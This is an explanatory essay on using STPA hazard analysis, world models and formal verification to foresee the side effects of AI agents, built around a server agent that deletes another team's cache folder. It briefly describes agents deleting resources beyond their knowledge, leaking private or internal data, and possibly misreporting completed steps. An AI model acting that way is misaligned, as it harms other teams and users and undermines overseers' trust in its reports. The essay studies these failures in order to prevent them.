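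Google had a similar accident with ordinary software. In an article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, Google engineers describe a program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than its share. In 2021, the program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota below what the service needed. The system delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone that the change was pending. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

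Engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the program calculated quotas and less to where its usage figures came from. The delay also shows a limit of staging an agent's changes, since time to object helps only people who know they have a reason to.

### Losses and hazards on the shared server

The first of STPA's four steps is to decide which losses to prevent. A loss is damage to anything that a stakeholder values, including health, property, money, and reputation. The safety engineer lists the system's stakeholders, asks what they value, and defines a corresponding loss for each value.

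On the shared server, the stakeholders include the agent's user, every other team with an account, the staff who pay the cloud bill, and the customers who receive reports. Their losses might be:

- L-1: A team can't do its work.
- L-2: The company spends money that nobody approved.
- L-3: Customers receive late or incorrect reports.
- L-4: Someone takes the blame for a problem they didn't cause.

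The engineer then identifies hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions, and that the system's designers can do something about. Three hazards cover these losses:

- H-1: Data that a program needs is missing or incomplete where the program looks for it (L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4).
- H-2: A program can run up large charges before anyone notices (L-2).
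- H-3: The shared disk has too little room for scheduled work (L-1, L-3).

Leveson and Thomas warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the list of hazards is supposed to define what "unsafe" means.

Reversing a hazard gives a constraint on the system. H-1 becomes "data that a program needs must be present and complete where the program looks for it". The engineer can add a fallback constraint, such as "if the data is missing, someone must find out before the program spends more than $50". Neither constraint mentions the weekly job, so the engineer can write both knowing only that several teams run programs on the server.

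### Who controls what

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. The same information fits in a table.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Agent | "Free 200 GB" | The agent's report |
| Agent | Shared storage | List, search, delete | Folder sizes, search results, success messages |
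| Other team | Weekly job | Code and schedule | Whether the job finished, and when |
| Weekly job | Its 40 workers, which read from shared storage or download from the cloud | Process these files | Finished work or errors |
| Finance staff | Cloud spending | Budgets | The monthly bill |

The weekly job also produces the reports for customers, who complain to the analyst responsible for them if they arrive late.

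According to Leveson and Thomas, just drawing a control structure can expose flaws, such as controllers that lack the feedback they need to choose safe commands, or feedback that goes to people who can't act on it. The server has both flaws. The agent can delete a folder but gets no feedback from the programs that read it. The finance staff see the bill, but they don't control deletions, and the bill doesn't show why the downloads happened.

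The engineer can begin without knowing about the weekly job. The handbook recommends starting with broad categories and adding detail later, so the first version could say "other teams' programs". The engineer would then ask each team what it runs, and the other team would mention the job.

### Unsafe forms of "delete folder"

In the third step, the engineer asks when each command would be unsafe. An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under the worst conditions. There are four types: the controller doesn't give a command the system needs, gives one that causes a hazard, gives one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops one too soon or continues it too long.

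| Type | Unsafe form of "delete folder" | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent deletes nothing when scheduled work is about to run out of disk space | H-3 | The agent must free the space or alert someone before the work starts |
| Given | The agent deletes a folder that another account's program still needs | H-1, H-2 | No deletion without a check of reads by other accounts |
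| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes the folder before the other team has switched its job to a new copy | H-1 | No deletion until the other team confirms the switch |
| Wrong duration | The agent stops partway through and leaves a folder that looks complete | H-1 | The folder must disappear in one step or not at all |

The first row shows how STPA differs from an impact penalty that treats doing nothing as harmless. If the disk fills up, the other team's job may fail as well, so the agent can cause a loss by being too cautious.

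The context has to describe the actual state of the world, not what the controller believes. Writing "The agent deletes a folder that it wrongly believes nobody needs" would be an error at this stage because it mixes the unsafe action with one possible cause, and the engineer looks for causes in the fourth step.

The engineer also keeps an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard already exists, since the safeguard may not work. At PocketOS, for example, the backups were in the volume that the agent deleted.

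Leveson and Thomas say the four types are provably complete. That completeness applies to the ways a command can be unsafe, but not to the contexts that make it unsafe. Someone still has to think of a context such as "another account's program still needs it", and can't use the table to prove that no other context matters.

### Loss scenarios

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. Thomas sorts the explanations into four classes: the controller decides badly despite good feedback, the controller has bad feedback, a sound command gets lost or distorted on the way, or the command arrives correctly but the controlled system responds badly. For example, an agent might order the deletion of old logs that nobody needs, but the log folder contains a link to the cache, and the delete tool follows the link and removes the cache too.

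Here are two scenarios for the shared server.

An agent looks for something to delete because its disk is nearly full. It assumes that nobody outside its team uses the cache folder. It searches only its team's repository, and its instructions don't tell it to check which accounts have read the folder. The search finds nothing, so the agent keeps its assumption and deletes the folder. Another team's job uses the folder and has to download the files again.

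*The weekly job keeps spending.* Each of the job's 40 workers checks for the shared copy, finds it missing, and downloads its own. No worker knows what the other 39 are doing. The workers discard their copies when they finish, so the same thing happens the following week. The finance staff see the cost only in the monthly bill. By then, four runs have cost

4 × $864 = $3,456

at the same price per GB.

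In the second scenario, the job's design contributes to the loss as much as the deletion does. The job therefore needs a constraint that if the shared copy is missing, the workers must not each download the data, and the job must alert its team. This would limit the damage whether an agent, a person or a broken disk removed the folder.

The first scenario makes the constraint on the agent more precise. A check of reads over the past 24 hours would usually miss a weekly job, so the check has to cover at least the longest gap between runs. A five-week check would catch weekly and monthly jobs but might miss a yearly one.

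The harness could enforce this rule by refusing a delete command until the check has run. The agent would not need to know about the weekly job beforehand, because the check would show that another team's account had read the folder. The agent's environment model would then include the job.

### What the analysis adds to the agent's search

The agent searched only from what was already in its model of the environment, so it never found the job. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses that anyone affected could suffer and works back to the actions that could cause them. If the loss is that the company spends money nobody approved, an analyst would identify the programs that can spend money, then trace what those programs need, which includes the folder.

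This route leads to all three harms in the original case (the bill, the delay and the blame) and to two others. A half-deleted folder could give customers incorrect reports, which might be worse than late ones, and the download bill could recur every week.

The example isn't evidence that STPA works, because anyone who writes it already knows about the weekly job. The quota example has a similar weakness, since the outage happened in 2021 and the engineers published their analysis later. A fair test has to compare methods on systems whose hazards the participants don't know.

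### Comparisons with older methods

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) ran an experiment with 21 students to compare safety analysis methods. Three groups of seven analyzed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, and wrote down the safety requirements it found.

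| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Groups using STPA found the most requirements, 36% more than groups using FMEA. Part of that lead came from extra time, because they took 23% longer and found only about 10% more per minute. The STPA groups used nearly all of the two-hour limit, so they might have found more with a longer one.

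The experiment produced only three analyses per method, all by people with little experience. The percentages are shares of the requirements that the three methods found combined, not of all the requirements that exist. Even so, no method found half of that total, which is a good reason not to rely on a single analysis.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system and compared the results with an earlier STPA analysis of the same system. It concluded that the two methods gave similar results and that neither was clearly better. This may be because the system is fairly self-contained, with sensors, controllers and brakes that an engineer can list. An agent on a company server affects people and programs that don't appear in any parts list, so STPA's broader starting point might matter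 more there, but neither study tested this.

These results don't support the handbook's strongest claims. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found and more, and took much less time and money. In the student experiment, however, STPA was the slowest method. Leveson and Thomas also developed STPA themselves, and their evidence comes partly from presentations at their own workshops.

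Google's experience suggests that STPA is at least practical for large software systems. Its engineers report that an analysis takes weeks of an engineer's time, and that they have found hundreds of scenarios this way and fixed some before any outage. They don't say how many of these scenarios another method would have found.

### From hazards to rules for tool calls

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to language-model agents. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues, even though each tool works as instructed.

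The researchers start with the stakeholders, who include the other people at the meeting. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The others value prompt news, so another loss is a late notice. From these losses, the researchers derive two requirements and turn them into rules that software can check:

- An email must not contain information that is private from its recipient.
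- After every change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to each person attending.

The first rule limits where data can go, and the second sets the order of tool calls. A program outside the agent would check each call before it runs, and could block it, allow it, require another call, or ask the user to confirm. In this scheme, the constraint on the server agent would be a rule about order that requires a check for reads by other accounts before every deletion.

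Doshi and colleagues have built only a formal model of the scheme, in a language called Alloy, and the program that would intercept a real agent's calls is still a proposal. Alloy's analyzer examines every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the model lacked the rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule events and notify people under the rules. This is good evidence that the rules achieve their purpose in the model.

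The program would also need each tool to have labels for what it can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. If a tool labels a medical appointment as public, the rules will let it through. A formal check also can't show that the list of losses was complete. Doshi and colleagues recommend agents with narrow tasks, because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that can do almost anything.

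*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) also argues for putting safety into the system around an agent, as industries do for people who make mistakes. It notes that an agent may misreport which steps it completed, or may not know what a tool does. In the paper's example, a tool named "deliver pizza" fires a cannon. An agent that chose carefully when to deliver pizza would still cause damage, but an engineer who traced the command to its actual effect would find the problem.

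### Testing a controller that nobody can read

Engineers use STPA to work out why a controller would choose an unsafe action, but they can't simply read the beliefs of a neural network. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) replaced part of the analysis with experiments. They trained a simulated delivery drone by trial and error, divided its mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and tested obstacle avoidance under different conditions.

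With no wind, the drone got past a tree every time. Its success rate was 95% in a wind of 4.5 meters per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. The researchers concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 meters per second. That limit seems generous, because if the 95% came from 20 flights, as in the tests whose flight paths they recorded, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 22%.

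The analysis also found that, even without wind, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the 0.25-meter minimum the researchers had set. An ordinary test would have counted these flights as successes because the drone didn't crash, even though it had entered a hazardous state.

The researchers then added wind to the drone's training, but didn't report whether this helped. They acknowledge that their method may not find every loss scenario. The method tests only the disturbances that someone chose to include, so a similar test of the server agent would cover a hidden reader of the folder only if someone had included one.

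*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends the method to the way a system learns. Its version, *DeepSTPA*, includes decisions made during development as well as during use. In the paper's own comparison, DeepSTPA found more hazards, causes and remedies than ordinary STPA, but it was more complex and took longer. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied three systems-safety methods, including STPA, to an AI company's internal use of coding agents and found that the methods' results complemented one another.

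### The safety engineer's own blind spots

Safety engineers have incomplete models too. If nobody lists damage to reputation as a loss, nothing later in the analysis will protect the analyst who took the blame. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early, but somebody must represent a hazard, at least in general terms, before it can appear in the analysis.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) makes it more likely that somebody will identify side effects that the agent's model leaves out. The engineer interviews people who know things the agent doesn't, and asks what they value instead of asking about a particular folder. The engineer can also write a rule that covers unknown cases. For example, requiring the agent to check for reads by other accounts before it deletes a folder protects jobs that nobody mentioned in the interviews, as long as those jobs read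 the folder during the period the check covers.

The choice of boundary can undo this advantage. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a system is an abstraction and that the analyst decides what belongs in it. They recommend including the parts the designers can partly control. If the designers work for the agent's team, they might draw the boundary around that team's code and leave out the weekly job, just as the agent did. For an agent, a better minimum is everything its permissions allow it to change, plus everyone who can use those things. On the shared server, that would include every team with access to the disk.

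Different engineers also get different results. Carlucci and colleagues say that others working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which make people's judgments open to inspection but still depend on them. Thomas proposes a stricter procedure that uses fixed sentence patterns to write loss scenarios, and reports that it makes the results depend less on who does the work. In every trial over eight years, the procedure also revealed scenarios that earlier work had overlooked, which means that a finished STPA analysis can leave a lot out.

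*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) says that developers of machine-learning products rarely use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), partly because it takes time and experienced specialists. Google has built its own STPA training course because it needs more of these specialists.

An agent may take thousands of actions a day, and nobody could analyze each one in this way. But one analysis can cover every deletion on a shared server. Suppose it costs $8,000 of engineers' time, and that the resulting rule prevents a 5% chance of an $864 loss on each clean-up. The rule then saves $43.20 per clean-up on average and pays for the analysis after

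$8,000 / $43.20 ≈ 185 clean-ups.

At 100 clean-ups a month, that takes just under two months. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the checks. The company would also have to update the analysis when teams add new kinds of programs or change how they pay for cloud services. A full analysis would rarely be worthwhile for an agent that one person uses on a private laptop.

### Language models as safety engineers

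Language models could reduce the effort that hazard analysis takes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* proposes that they do part of a modified System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), with people overseeing the critical steps. It is a position paper that illustrates the approach with an example but does not measure how well it works.

A language-model tool for STPA can itself mislead people about safety. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built such a tool and then used STPA to analyze it. They note that it may, for example, cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, write a constraint too vague to test, or keep no record of which prompt produced which result.

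Their tool doesn't rely on the model to remember all four types of unsafe action. The model first lists the losses, hazards, controllers and commands. Ordinary code then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type. With five controllers that have three commands each, that makes

5 × 3 × 4 = 60 entries.

The model must fill each entry with an unsafe action or explain why none applies. Other code checks the finished analysis for problems such as vague wording and unverified standards.

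This prevents the model from skipping an entry, but not from leaving out a controller. If the model doesn't list the weekly job, the code creates no entries for it, and the rest of the analysis can look complete. On three systems (a car's emergency brake, a medical pump and a drone's landing controller), GPT-4o found an average of 45 unsafe actions per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 found 183. Both are old models, and a longer list isn't necessarily better, but a gap this large means a user can't judge an analysis by whether every entry is filled in.

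The researchers also wrote 21 principles for the tool, such as not inventing facts and stating its limits. They tested these on 20 requests designed to provoke bad behavior and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The principles improved the average score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest improved it only to 1.05. The test didn't measure how many real hazards the tool missed.

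The tool's analysis of itself is harder to interpret. Tetteh and colleagues derived eight further rules for managing such a tool, such as logging every call to the model. A pair of strong models mentioned all eight when analyzing the tool, and a weaker pair mentioned three. But the models' instructions already contained the rules, and the researchers counted mentions by searching for keywords. In one run without any of the principles, the weaker pair mentioned six. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the count doesn't measure how good the instructions are.

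For the shared server, a language model could usefully draft the list of stakeholders and generate questions about who else might need the folder. But someone would have to send those questions to the other team, because a model that has access only to the agent's repository and search results can't answer them.

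## What an adequate model of the environment would contain

An agent can foresee what deleting a folder will do without a complete model of the server. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model only needs to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. A subway map, for example, can leave out the streets. For an agent that has to avoid harmful side effects, the relevant properties are those that link its actions to shared resources, other users, downstream services, budgets, and people's beliefs and relationships.

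### What to represent and where to find it

| Group | What the agent has to represent | Possible source | How the source falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resources | Who else reads or writes the resource | Access logs | Logs expire, and some servers never record reads |
| Other users | Who is responsible for the work that uses it | Ownership records | The named owner has left or changed teams |
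| Downstream services | Which services depend on it | Dependency maps | Hand-drawn maps go out of date; maps based on network traffic miss links that are rarely active |
| Downstream services | Which automatic rules a change will trigger | Previews of changes | A preview usually covers only one tool's own changes |
| Budgets | Who pays, and how much | Price lists and past bills | A price list gives the price per GB, not the number of GB |
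| Beliefs and relations | Who will get a notification | Guest lists and alert settings | These don't show who will forward it or what readers will conclude |
| All five | What nobody can reverse | Backup records and refund terms | A backup may be incomplete, or the same deletion may destroy it |

The agent could have calculated the $864 bill only by combining facts from several sources. The access log might show that another team's account read the folder last Sunday, and an ownership record would name someone to ask. The job's code would show that each of 40 workers downloads whatever it can't find, and the price list would give the rate of $0.09 per GB.

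To combine them, the agent has to recognize the same thing under different names. Gupta and colleagues attribute 73.5% of errors to models confusing a readable name, such as a username, with the unique identifier that the database needed. The folder on the shared server could have one path in the agent's repository and another in the weekly job's code.

Even accurate records can mislead. A recent read doesn't prove that anyone needs a folder, because a backup program may read every file each night. Previews can also leave out side effects. Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud services, can list the changes it is about to make, but not how another company's software will react to them.

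The records are also scattered. Neumann and Singh (2026) note in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party to an AI system typically sees only the components it manages. In their example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One component retrieves the employee's messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about a passing remark. To foresee this, someone would have to know how the components are connected and who receives the report.

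*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) concludes that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable. It divides the responsibility among developers, the companies that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects.

### Ways to fill the gaps

A company can give the agent records of what its actions changed, such as the database logs in World of Workflows, but the agent gets these only after it acts.

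An agent could use past records to forecast the effects of its actions. Gupta and colleagues recommend that an agent predict the log entries before it acts, compare them with the real ones, and correct its model where they differ. In their equipment example, an agent could learn this way that an employee's clearance drops when they have more than three items. But it couldn't learn this rule from logs in which nobody ever had more than three.

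Delayed effects are harder to learn. If a deletion on a server causes downloads, the server's log records the deletion, but the downloads show up days later on the cloud company's bill. A program can learn the connection only if it has both records and can match them. Models aren't yet good at working backward from effects to causes. When Gupta and colleagues showed models a set of database changes and asked which actions had caused them, the models scored below 30%.

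*Simulation* lets an agent try an action on a copy of the system. The copy has to include the other programs and run long enough for side effects to appear, which on the shared server means until the weekly job next starts.

*Probing* means taking a small, reversible action to see what happens. Suppose the agent moves 1 GB of the cache to another disk and waits for a week. When the job next runs, its workers download the missing gigabyte, at a cost of

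1 GB × $0.09 per GB × 40 = $3.60.

The probe works only if someone is looking for its effects. Someone watching the server's network traffic would discover the job for less than half a percent of the full bill, but nobody would notice $3.60 on a monthly invoice. Some effects also can't be tested on a small scale. An agent can't find out whether outside partners would mind an unnecessary invitation by sending them one, because that invitation could already bother them.

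*Asking the people affected* can reveal things that no record contains, such as a job that a team plans to start next month. The list of accounts with access to the folder shows whom to ask, even if the agent knows nothing about their work. An open question such as "What would break or cost more if this folder disappeared?" is better than "Do you use this folder?" because an engineer may not know that a program reads it.

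### Predicting violations in office work

LatentRiskBench, the set of paired office workflows described earlier, shows that a small model of the environment can achieve a lot if it contains the right information. The checker reconstructed only a few properties of each workflow: what content it had gathered, what files it had produced, where those files were going, who had approved them, how sensitive the data was, and whether the work still matched the user's request.

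Cong and colleagues repeated their test with four models larger than GPT-4o-mini, which they had used in the main experiment. The larger models caught 7% to 13% of the violations when given only the final action, and 88% to 97% when given the reconstructed state. They had no clear advantage over GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that the information a model had mattered more than its ability. Better detection sometimes came with more false alarms, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caught the most violations but cleared only 82% of the harmless actions.

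The researchers also checked four weeks of work by a real company's marketing agent, which drafts advertisements and prepares email campaigns. In 61% of the workflows that carried a risk, the agent proposed a final action that would have broken company policy. In one case, it was about to send a campaign draft to an outside marketing platform, which was routine, but the draft contained internal pricing information that the agent had picked up earlier. The agent looked safe when judged only by results, since it finished 92% of its tasks and only 8% of outcomes broke policy.

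The researchers confirmed such predictions by replaying each flagged action in a sandbox and using fixed rules to decide whether it broke policy. The check typically took 430 milliseconds and cost $0.0028 per action, so a company could afford to run it often.

These results depend on written policies, which the researchers used to decide which properties to track. If no policy mentions other teams' cloud bills, someone building a checker this way would have no reason to make it track them.

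### What a competent agent must have learned

Capable agents may learn the missing parts of their models without help. A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) seems to support this hope. It implies that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

In the theorem, the environment is always in one of a finite number of states. P is the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. A goal can have several steps that the agent must complete in order. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each such probability, with an error of at most

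|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a researcher wants to find out how often restarting a program fixes a certain fault. The agent must restart the program on 100 occasions when the fault occurs, and it can aim for either "at most k restarts work" or "more than k restarts work". Its first action commits it to one goal. A competent agent will usually choose the more likely goal. If restarts work 30% of the time, the agent's choice switches as k increases past about 30, so the researcher can estimate the success rate from the agent's choices.

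Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, and the average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random, and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough. The result still assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and that the environment's rules never change. Both assumptions fail on a company server, where some harm is irreversible and another team can add a new job.

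The error bound is also loose for rare effects. With n = 101 and δ = 10%, an agent's implied estimate of a 50% chance can be wrong by at most 7.5 percentage points. For a 1% chance, the bound is about 1.5 points, so an agent this competent could still act as if the effect never happened.

### Effects that no goal depends on

The theorem also gives no guarantee about things that make no difference to the agent's goals. For example, the server's state could be split into x, which covers the disk and the agent's own repository, and y, the other team's cloud bill. If all the agent's goals concern x, and y never affects x, an agent that ignores y can still perform perfectly on all of them. It makes the same choices whether deleting the folder adds $864 to y or adds nothing, so no method could recover this effect from its choices.

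An agent that had learned only from its own team's tasks could do them all very well without learning anything about the weekly job. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires competence at goals that involve every part of the state, such as "free 200 GB, then keep the other team's next bill below $50".

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of each action can perform perfectly without any predictive model. They stress that their main theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. The model could therefore contain the information without it affecting the agent's report, as with the agent that never considered transfer charges.

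The theorem suggests a way to train agents to learn about their side effects. If developers include tasks that an agent can complete only by keeping other teams' jobs running and their costs low, a competent agent will have to learn what affects those jobs and costs. However, developers can only design such tasks for side effects they have already thought of.

More training can't make an agent's model complete. Gupta and colleagues cite Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis" that the true state of the world is too large for an agent to represent. One reason is that the world contains other agents. If ten agents with equal amounts of memory share a server, no agent can store everything the other nine have stored. Whoever builds the model therefore has to choose what to leave out. A hazard analysis such as STPA can guide that choice by starting from the losses people want to prevent.

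### Proofs that depend on a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees of safety and that testing alone can't provide them. The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

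For the shared server, the specification could be "no deletion causes more than $50 of unapproved spending". An agent would have to submit each deletion to the verifier, which would allow it only with a proof that it meets the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no explicit model. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, and level 3 is a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 is a model proven to agree with the laws of physics. Level 5 again has no model, because the safety proof covers every possible world.

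The main criticism is that such a proof is reliable only if its world model is accurate. If the model leaves out the weekly job, the verifier can produce a valid proof that deleting the cache folder does no harm. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a popular program for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal has "just moved" the difficulty "around a bit", since someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

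A reader of Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gave an example close to the shared-server case. An engineer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because that is a fact about the program. But to prove that the program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, the engineer would need to include the code of every system the program might contact.

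Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1%, that is about 90% over 100 steps. The formula is correct, but someone has to estimate ε, and an engineer who has never thought about other teams' jobs will probably set it too low.

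A better answer is to make the model cautious. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's co-authors, explains that a model can be accurate without being exact, for instance by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. On the shared server, a cautious model could assume that any account with access to the folder might need it, and might spend up to its limit if the folder disappeared. This assumption would cover the weekly job even if the model didn't include that job specifically.

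But the verifier would then reject nearly every deletion on a shared disk. To get useful proofs, the company would have to change the server itself. If it limited automatic downloads to a total of $50 until someone approved more, the verifier could prove that the deletion met the spending rule. The other team's reports might still be late, because the specification doesn't mention them.

The co-author's reply also recommends monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a safer mode when observations differ from the model's predictions. This would limit harms that show up quickly in the monitored data, but not delayed harms like the download bill.

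Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system capable of endangering humanity would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true of deliberate plans, but it doesn't apply to accidents, such as the harm the server agent caused because its model was poor.

Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. For example, an engineer on another team could read the assumption "no other program uses this folder" in the model and correct it if it is wrong.

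Some supporters of formal proof have a narrower aim. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, writes that the goal is to design infrastructure that people can verify and to protect it from attack. Proofs are more practical for a system that engineers build to be simple and closed than for a company server that has grown over many years.

The main research program behind the proposal has moved in this direction. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, launched the program to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA announced that the program would stop selecting a team to build specialized AI for this purpose, because general models were improving so quickly, and would expand its tools for modeling and proof instead.

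In May 2026, Ammann added in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such verifiers had become less likely. The program now focuses first on cybersecurity. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to find, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

### When to stop looking

Every addition to a model costs something, and at some point the next addition costs more than the harm it would prevent. The earlier calculation for a message to the other teams extends to several checks in a row. The chance of a hidden job again starts at 5%, and finding the job saves $842.40, the difference between 40 downloads and one. The expected saving from each check is the current chance of a hidden job, times the chance that the check would find it, times $842.40. The table shows three possible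 checks with assumed costs and detection rates. The agent makes each check only if the previous ones found nothing, and the calculation assumes that a job missed by one check is no more likely than others to be missed by the next.

| Check | Chance of a hidden job beforehand | Chance of finding it | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search five weeks of access logs | 5% | 70% | $29.48 | $0.50 |
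| Ask the other teams | 1.55% | 80% | $10.48 | $10 |
| Read all the other teams' code | 0.31% | 95% | $2.52 | $200 |

The agent should search the logs, ask the other teams, and then stop. Asking is worth much less than the $34.56 calculated earlier, mainly because the log search has made a hidden job less likely. After both checks, a 0.31% chance of a hidden job remains, with an expected loss of $2.72, which is too small to justify spending $200 to remove most of it.

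Asking is a close decision that small changes in the assumptions would reverse. If teams have also forgotten the jobs that are missing from the logs, asking will find fewer of them and won't be worth $10. If the job instead ran four times before anyone noticed the cost, the total would be $3,456 and asking would be worth about $43. Reading all the code would still be worth only about $10.

A check can also pay for itself over many actions. If someone reads all the code once and records which programs use which folders, later clean-ups could use that map. At $2.52 per clean-up, the map would repay the $200 after 80 similar clean-ups, if it stayed accurate that long. A check priced at $0.0028, like the automated one by Cong and colleagues, would be worthwhile without reuse even if it had only a 1 in 300,000 chance of saving the $842.40.

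The calculation includes only harms that somebody has thought of and priced, so an agent that follows it stops checking too early. It also counts costs to the whole company. The agent's team pays for the checks, while the other team pays for the downloads. If the agent counted only its own team's costs, each check would seem worthless, and it would delete the folder without looking.
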